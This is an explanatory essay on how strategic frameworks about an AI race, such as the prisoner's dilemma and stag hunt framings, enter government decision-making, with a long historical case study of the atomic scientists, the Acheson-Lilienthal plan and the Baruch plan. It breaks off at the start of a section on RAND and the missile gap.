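# How strategic frameworks about transformative AI enter government decision-making

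## Expert communities, frames and the evidence of influence

Governments sometimes have to set policy on a technology that few officials understand, as they did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s and are doing now with advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the questions they face are strategic, such as whether a country could live with a rival's lead and whether an agreement with that rival is worth seeking. Technical knowledge alone doesn't answer these questions. Officials get their answers from scientists, strategists, company executives and essayists, and also learn from them what their own country's interests are supposed to be. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in environmental, economic and arms control policy, and their concepts apply to AI, though imperfectly.

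A *frame* is a description of a problem that establishes what kind of problem it is, who the actors are and which responses make sense. "The United States and China are in a race to build advanced AI" is a frame. A *strategic framework* combines a frame with a theory of what will happen and a recommended course for the state. For example, a framework might combine the race frame with a prediction that the winner will dominate the loser and advice to build faster and slow the rival down. A framework reaches officials through a *channel*, such as an elite endorser, think tank, commission, staffer or lobbyist. Some channels cross borders, as in *Track 2 dialogue*, where unofficial experts from two countries talk and often report back to their governments. *Export controls*, which are rules that forbid or license the sale of specified goods or knowledge abroad, come up repeatedly in frameworks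 about AI.

Strictly, an *arms race* is a competition in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, traces such races to the security dilemma, in which a state arms for its own protection, its neighbours cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and they arm in turn. Writers on AI use the phrase much more loosely, for any contest to lead, including commercial ones.

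The stakes depend on the kind of AI. *Transformative AI* means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* would be far more capable still. Some strategists think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. Rendall and colleagues consider a race for that advantage profoundly dangerous. They also observe that the belief that a race is already under way has taken hold in the United States.

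### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Theories of international relations often start from states that know their interests and ask how they pursue them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, doubted the starting point. If decision-makers do not understand the technical side of a problem, how would they know what their state wants from it? Haas's answer was that they learn it from an *epistemic community*, "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain". Four features define one:

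1. Members share normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act.
2. They share causal beliefs, drawn from their analysis of the problem, about which policies lead to which outcomes.
3. They share notions of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and validating knowledge in their field.
4. They have a common policy enterprise: they direct their professional competence at a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

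The causal sequence runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalisation. Protection of the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, illustrates it. The uncertainty arose in the 1970s, when chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the layer. Ministers could not judge the warning unaided. Nor could they safely wait for proof, because early studies predicted damage before anyone had detected it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes this point about the early studies from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway and uses it to argue against delay on AI. Atmospheric scientists then supplied the interpretation, a chain of causes running from the spray can to the stratosphere, which gave governments a reason to restrain their own chemical industries. Institutionalisation comes when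 members of the expert community settle into advisory and regulatory bodies, so that their advice becomes routine and outlasts the original alarm. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases.

Haas thought habit was strong enough that officials often consult experts only after a crisis or a failed policy makes them notice how little they understand. Experts may then have the most power when they rule out alternatives that, given their understanding of causes, cannot work. This shortens the list before any politician chooses from it. Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue applies the theory to nuclear arms control, where the experts were largely strategists interpreting the behaviour of a rival state.

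Two of Haas's qualifications are important for AI. First, leaders may consult experts for cover, either to justify a policy they already want or to have somebody to blame if it fails, though Haas thought experts brought in this way could still end up steering policy. Second, the theory concerns experts' influence and doesn't address whether their advice is correct, so experts can agree and get their way while being disastrously wrong. A footnote in the essay cites the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that prevailed in Europe before 1914, as a warning about what shared understandings can lead to.

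### Policy windows and securitisation

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave a less flattering account of expertise in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop and keep alive, and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the national mood. Policy changes when somebody joins the streams during a short opening, called a *policy window*. Solutions often exist before the problem they end up solving, because advocates keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whatever crisis comes along. In this account, experts with finished proposals seek out officials, rather than being sought out by uncertain officials as Haas described.

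The two theories explain success differently. If a government adopts something that a think tank proposed five years earlier, Haas's theory suggests that the think tank taught officials something, while Kingdon's suggests that an election or a scare made an old idea convenient. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, notes that public health experts tend to blame their own poor communication when governments ignore them, and that theories of the policy process offer other explanations. Experts who take credit when governments listen may be overlooking those explanations too.

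Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, makes expertise less important still. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that an issue becomes a security issue when political actors succeed in presenting it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) stresses that the audience must accept this claim. If an official declares Chinese AI hardware in Europe a security threat, for example, European firms that have had good experience with the equipment may not be persuaded. If the audience does accept the claim, measures that would ordinarily need years of consultation can bypass normal procedure and be adopted quickly.

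*Threat inflation* means stating a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. It is a separate charge from securitisation, since a government can securitise a real danger. AI presents two possible existential threats, a rival state that gets ahead and a machine that escapes control, and they call for nearly opposite responses. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that no state can outlive humanity, so every state ought to treat a threat to humanity as a threat to itself, and that states' failure to do so counts against realist theory. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) replies that this failure need not be irrational, because a state may judge that removing the danger to everyone would expose it to a likelier danger from its rival. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* identifies a gap in securitisation theory, which accounts well for AI's arrival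 on the security agenda but poorly for what governments then do, whether that is a chip embargo, a crash programme or a treaty.

### Whether AI strategists form an epistemic community

The people who advise governments on the strategic meaning of AI fall well short of the shared causal beliefs that Haas's definition requires. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) gathers papers that the University of Pennsylvania centre commissioned jointly with RAND. Its contributors debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A more basic disagreement is over whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, which the case for racing assumes. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so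 cancel its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a theorist of war, answers that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

Strategists of superintelligence also lack shared tests of validity. Atmospheric chemists could eventually send up instruments to test their claims, but these strategists have no past case to examine. They argue from nuclear analogies, formal models, forecasts and benchmark scores, and disagree about how much weight each deserves. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of their capabilities are often wrong. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers maintain that it has already arrived. This disagreement over whether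 AGI already exists suggests that specialists lack common criteria of proof.

These communities also hold different values. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three camps using one manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and wants development halted or strictly controlled. The investor Marc Andreessen treats growth through technology as the source of everything good and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute dismisses both futures and focuses on harms to marginalised communities today. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story narrows the governance options its adherents regard as viable. Because their evidence is three texts, it shows what the camps leave out but not whether any government dropped an option because of them.

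Experts may also have a financial stake in the policies they advise on. Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how their members respond when the facts turn against them. Experts whose causal beliefs prove wrong withdraw from the debate, while an interest group carries on. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that the experts policymakers consult on AI often work for the major suppliers or have ties to them, and often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate. An executive who opposes a safety rule because it would let China take the lead would pass Haas's test only if they dropped the objection once the claim about China proved false.

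AI strategists as a whole are not an epistemic community. In Haas's account, economists as a whole are not one either, though a school within the profession, such as the Keynesians, may qualify. Smaller circles of AI strategists come much closer, such as the researchers who worry about loss of control or the security specialists who think advanced chips decide national power. These rival communities compete for the same officials. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, hypothesised that a more cohesive group will probably have more influence, which would favour a small circle with one clear message over a large, divided field. Haas noted that where evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. Officials can pick the school that suits them, so researchers studying influence need to find out why officials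 listened to that school rather than another.

### How a payoff table removes an option

Writing a frame down as a game shows most clearly how it works. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
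|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Racing is better for A either way, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Neither can rely on a promise of mutual restraint, because each would gain by breaking it.

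| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only two kinds of outcome have changed value. Joint restraint is now worth 4 to each side, and racing while the other side restrains is worth 3. Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B restrains. Restraint gives A an expected 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. Racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice once *q* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Both sides may still race, since a state that expects the other to race should race too, but mutual restraint is also stable because neither side gains by leaving it.

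An adviser who presents AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma makes arms control look naive before discussion begins. If the adviser presented the same situation, with the same chips and laboratories, as a stag hunt, officials would discuss inspections and how to raise *q*, the probability that the other side cooperates. The frame determines which payoff table officials use, and those who see only one may never learn that somebody chose it.

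Abraham and colleagues built a model to show policymakers what determines which table is right. The state that develops AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and if either state hurries, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A cautious state facing a hurrying one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A state that hurries while the other is cautious therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a coordination game if the loss is larger. For example, if the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and *x* is one quarter, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if officials put the loss from the shared risk at 1, but a coordination game if they put it at 3. The model is mathematically neutral, as Abraham and colleagues say, but the title of their report names only the prisoner's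 dilemma.

They also model the game over many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unknown point and ordinary AI progress earning returns until then. If careful development earns more of these returns than hurried development, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint can hold even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A forecast that AGI is imminent removes that possibility. Claims about timelines therefore affect strategy even when the forecaster offers no advice on it.

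A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a similar result from the probability of catastrophe. If winning is worth *W*, catastrophe would do harm *D*, and *p* is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence fails to control it, then building while the other side pauses has a negative expected value once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. A reader objected that the prize may be larger for an individual leader, for whom superintelligence could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The objection is fair, because the decision depends on the payoffs to whoever makes it, which may differ from the nation's.

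Much of the emotion in talk of a race comes from how bad it would be to come second. That payoff does not affect that threshold, but it does matter in the stag hunt. A speaker who equates defeat with subjugation might replace the 1 that a lone restrainer receives with −5, and restraint would then require *q* above seven eighths. Katzke and Futerman, who argue for mutual restraint, illustrate the trust dilemma with 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for the state left behind. With those figures, restraint is the better choice once *q* exceeds one ninth. All of these games are stag hunts, but the confidence needed that the rival will hold back ranges from very little to near certainty.

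Officials cannot look up any of the inputs. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America abstains. If it regards a Chinese success as just as bad as loss of control, it should build. If it put the chance of China building one at 5 per cent instead, it should abstain. The decision depends on an estimate of Chinese intentions that somebody has to supply.

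The two symmetrical tables also leave out the possibility that one state is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes it and finds four "strategic worlds". Two of them, *preemption* and *trust*, resemble the tables above. In preemption, which is most common when the states are level, racing is the only stable outcome. In *safe harmony*, both states pause out of self-interest. In *subversion*, the leader finds it rational to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The perceived harm of losing control largely determines which world applies. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising, though they concede that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely.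 This is a reason to scrutinise the model's inputs, such as the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe it attaches to racing, though it does not invalidate the algebra.

### Four tests of influence

Showing that a framework could rule out an option is much easier than showing that it did. Haas called the research method straightforward but painstaking: identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, show their influence on decision-makers at particular moments, find credible outcomes that this influence ruled out, and explore other explanations. For the cases that follow, the method reduces to four tests.

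Diaries, briefing papers, testimony and meeting records can show whether decision-makers were exposed to an idea, and when. The timing matters because an essay cannot have influenced an official who first read it a month after signing the order. Exposure is necessary for influence but does not prove it, since senior officials encounter many ideas and ignore most of them. An author's own recollection of having impressed a president is also weak evidence.

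Traces in official texts are better evidence of influence if the wording is distinctive. An unusual number or coined term is stronger evidence than a word like "race", which everyone uses, particularly if an earlier draft of the text lacks it. Even a close match may mean only that a speechwriter needed a phrase for a policy that others had already settled.

When strategists take government posts, outsiders can observe what Haas calls institutionalisation. A strategist who becomes an official no longer needs a channel to policymakers, and can write the framework into rules and train staff who will still be there after the next election. But leaders tend to appoint people who agree with them, so an appointment may be a result of the policy rather than its cause.

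The counterfactual test, whether the policy would have come anyway, is the hardest, and a framework can pass the other three tests and still fail it. The historian Bruce Kuklick takes roughly that view of the Cold War strategists, whose theories, in his view, mostly supplied justifications for what officials did for other reasons. Something similar may hold for AI. The discussion recorded in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community's success to its alignment with policymakers' existing preferences and priorities. Seeking such alignment is sensible for a lobbyist, but it makes influence harder to measure, because the better the advice fits what officials already wanted, the less reason there is to think it changed anything.

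Haas recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the same country before, during and after the community's activity. For AI, there are few cases to compare because very few states are in contention. It helps to ask separately why a policy exists and why it takes the form it does. Earlier studies of expert networks, as Haas read them, found that specialists influenced the form of particular policies, while the distribution of power strongly conditioned how far states followed them. A government determined to hold back a rival's industry will find some means of doing it, but experts may still decide whether it uses a tariff or a rule about one kind of chip, which have different consequences.

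All of this evidence comes from a skewed sample. Henderson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto who studies how policies spread, complains that research still focuses on cases of adoption although there is much to learn from the failures. The bias is probably worse for strategic ideas. Strategists whose framework prevailed write memoirs and attract biographers, while a memorandum that nobody acted on stays in an archive, so a history assembled from famous cases will make experts look more powerful than they are. Studying the losing side of those cases would partly correct this, because the winners usually had opponents, often with good credentials and access to the same officials, whose defeat needs as much explaining as the winners' success.

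## The atomic scientists and the US government, 1939 to 1946

Some writers now offer the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for AI. It began with a warning from a few physicists, whose framework was that Nazi Germany might build the weapon and the only safe course was to have it first. A few years later, many of the same people proposed a second framework. They argued that no country could keep a monopoly for long and that rivals left to themselves would race, so an international body should own the dangerous parts of the technology. The US government acted on the first framework, but it adopted the second only in name and abandoned it within a year. The scientists were far more famous when they proposed the second framework, so expertise alone can't explain the difference.

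### Einstein's letter and the slow response

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus, a process soon called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was working in New York, saw that fission might set off a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He feared that German physicists had seen this too. Szilard had no way of reaching President Franklin Roosevelt, so he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October 1939, ten weeks after it was dated (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

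The letter was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, called a bomb conceivable, though much less certain than a chain reaction, and thought it might be too heavy to carry by air. He gave his evidence about Germany in one short paragraph at the end: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein asked Roosevelt for a trusted go-between rather than a weapons programme. The go-between would keep departments informed, look for uranium ore and find private money for university laboratories.

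Eight days after Sachs's visit, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). Szilard attended the board's first meeting two days later. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the board's report of 1 November described a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The government's first contribution was $6,000.

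The idea reached Roosevelt, and he took it seriously enough to act within days, but he only set up a committee, which stalled. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, even Vannevar Bush, the president's closest scientific adviser, was sceptical of what he called "wild notions" of atomic bombs.

### The MAUD report

Better evidence came from Britain in 1940, when two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out the theory of a bomb made from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. They also proposed a strategy, writing that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to examine whether a bomb was possible.

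The M.A.U.D. Committee (1941) reported in July 1941. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a draft reached Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another senior science administrator, that month through an American liaison office in London. Einstein had only raised the possibility of a bomb, but the committee estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough, that an aircraft could carry the bomb, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. In August Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, travelled from Britain to find out why the Americans had done so little, and pressed them to build the bomb.

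Conant's change of mind is the best evidence that this worked, because historians rarely see an official reverse his view after meeting the evidence. He had argued for shelving uranium research until the war was over. In September, colleagues showed him plans for a definite weapon. *Moving Forward* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes him as telling them, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." The framework's claim that a bomb could be built persuaded him. He already accepted that Germany shouldn't have one first, so once he believed the claim, the race followed almost automatically.

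Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, without waiting for an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to finish checking them. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before going into production. Compton's committee reported in November that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned the findings on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK".

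By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, which makes the counterfactual test harder to apply. A country at war would probably have spent more on weapons research anyway. But the October meeting came two months before the attack, so the MAUD report can explain why the government began to explore a bomb seriously. The war probably explains much of the speed and scale that followed. A group of five took over broad policy: Bush, Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. The group included none of the refugee physicists who had raised the alarm.

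### What the Allies knew about the German bomb

The fear of Germany had reasonable grounds. According to HistoryNet, Germany led in discovery, started uranium research earlier, and quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy water plant after Allied attacks. Heavy water was an ingredient for one type of reactor.

In June 1942, however, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, this was because the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and because other weapons needed the materials and workers. German research continued, but on a far smaller scale than in the United States.

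Someone on the Allied side may have learned of the German decision almost at once. The writer Arnold Kramish claimed in 1986 that Paul Rosbaud, who spied for British intelligence, had reported it, though *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* concedes that the documentation is thin. Firm evidence came from the Alsos mission, an intelligence team sent into Europe by General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. In Italy two physicists told the team that Germany would need at least a decade to build a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of German nuclear scientists who had been working there. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one "in a reasonable time", as quoted in the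 museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The capture of the remaining sites and scientists at the end of the war confirmed his conclusion.

### Why the project continued

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, eight months after Strasbourg. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says the bomb's purpose gradually changed from a deterrent against Germany to a first-strike weapon as attention moved to Japan. On this account, scientists such as Szilard could move from enthusiasm to opposition without changing their own aims, because the project's purpose had changed.

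Only Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, acted on the change. He had joined to stop Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words, so it is weak evidence of American policy, though good evidence of what troubled him. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

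The colleagues who stayed gave Rotblat several reasons. Many wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide. When James Chadwick, a senior British physicist, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat could easily refute most of it, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so the colleagues who stayed never heard his argument.

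### Whether the scientists were wrong to race

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the race against Nazi Germany was a mistake, and discusses it alongside the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Nazis had no bomb, so the Manhattan Project deterred nobody. It cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons, and created secrets for Soviet spies to steal. Einstein and Szilard both came to regret their part.

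Yet the same article accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. Roosevelt approved it in January 1942, and Germany did not decide against a crash programme until June, so no spy could have reported that decision in time. A physicist who put the chance of a Nazi monopoly at only one in ten still had an excellent reason to support the spending. One reader of the article objected that the Allies had better options, namely winning the war before Germany could finish or sabotaging its plants. The Allies pursued both, but in 1942 they could not count on either.

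The failure to reconsider is much harder to defend. Groves had gone to some trouble to check the premise of the race, but the answer does not seem to have changed the plan. After November 1944 the case for the bomb rested on Japan and perhaps on the Soviet Union, which raised new questions about targets, warnings and how Moscow would respond. A proper review might still have concluded that the work should go on, since many thoughtful people accepted the argument that the bomb would save American lives. But when officials eventually took up those questions in the Interim Committee in May 1945, they assumed the bomb would be completed and discussed how to use it.

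### From Bohr to the Franck report

Some scientists were already worried about the next arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its account with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open negotiations on controlling it. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September, Bush and Conant advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

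In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the most developed wartime version of the argument. James Franck, a refugee physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, and Szilard was a member. The Franck report held that the United States could not keep the basic science secret, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

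Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 1 June, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Because eminent physicists disagreed, officials could follow the ones who shared their view, much as Haas's theory predicts for a divided community, and they stopped considering a demonstration.

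The report's forecast was nonetheless good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Groves had expected. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the public gave more weight to Groves's predictions because people assumed he had the most secret information. He also controlled who could discuss the subject, and secrecy rules stifled colleagues who thought the Soviets could find good uranium ore.

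### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

The bombing of Hiroshima opened a policy window. Scientists formed lobbying groups, and about thirty of them went to Washington in late 1945. In November President Harry Truman joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for international control of atomic energy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other four the physics and drafted much of their report.

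Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the obvious idea, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected it. Most of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 of them. Able scientists would not want a career of policing, and inspectors who did no research could not recognise a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Meanwhile each country would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion itself would be a reason to cheat. The alternative worked as follows:

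1. A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of every useful deposit.
2. It would own and run the mines, the refineries and all plants able to produce bomb material, eventually including the American ones.
3. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it unnoticed.
4. It would license safer work, such as research reactors, and lease countries "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not go into a bomb.
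5. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its own soil, others would have similar plants on theirs.
6. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, with the design of the bomb coming last.

The first two steps would have made cheating much easier to spot. An inspector at a uranium mine has to prove a bad motive under a simple ban, but under the plan any mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation, regardless of intent. The fifth step dealt with each side's fear of being the only one to keep its word. In the previous section's payoff tables, it raises a restrained state's payoff when its rival races, so the state needs less confidence in its rival to choose restraint.

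The plan had weak points. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing, which Oppenheimer suggested, does not work the way the consultants believed. Acheson's committee also stressed in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset, and it left the date to a later political decision, which a Soviet reader would have noticed.

### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

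Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the scientists' proposals for the Authority, the danger signals and the spreading of plants between countries. One sentence, on why the Authority must remain the "best-informed agency", repeats the consultants' report almost word for word. The second framework thus left more traces in official texts than Einstein's letter had.

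His changes concerned what each side would risk:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Soviet counterproposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | The Authority owns and operates both | Largely private industry, under the Authority's supervision | No international ownership |
| Violations | A clear early warning, after which other states act | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |
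| American bombs | Given up in stages, date left open | Disposed of once the whole system works | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. This would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. They suggest that Baruch may have wanted to limit the risk if the Soviet Union reneged, to protect private industry, and to avoid looking like a messenger boy for other people's ideas. The open dispute was over the great powers' formal veto in the Security Council. That veto probably mattered little, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, with or without a vote.

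The Soviet government had its own reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, draws on Stalin's papers and finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though this doesn't mean they wanted an agreement. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained to Molotov that their side appeared to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin was publicly endorsing strict international control. Skobel'tsyn seems to have improved the Soviet argument but had no effect on the bomb programme.

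According to the Department of Energy, the American army was demobilising fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the US government would not give up its deterrent without controls it considered adequate. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 had already made sharing atomic knowledge look reckless. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of the year the administration had lost any hope it once had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

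The scientists disliked Baruch's appointment but could do little about it. Truman, who had called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting the previous autumn, decided such matters with a small circle that excluded them. In 1941 they had needed to convince only Bush, who had direct access to Roosevelt, and the United States could carry out their proposal alone, in secret and against an enemy. International control required Truman to give up a weapon he already had, the American public to share a secret that about 70 per cent of them wanted to keep, and the Soviet Union to abandon its own unfinished bomb. Baruch's terms made it easier for Moscow to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood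 Truman would not give up his.

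## RAND's strategists and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, officials in Washington needed a way to deter a rival that also had the weapon. The experts who gained influence by addressing this problem were mostly economists, mathematicians and engineers, many of them at RAND, which now publishes studies of an AGI race. They argued that nuclear weapons made a country safe only if its bombers and missiles could survive a surprise attack and strike back. In the late 1950s this argument became mixed up with a simpler claim, that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This "missile gap" did not exist. The United States nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and historians disagree about how much the strategists influenced that decision.

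### RAND and systems analysis

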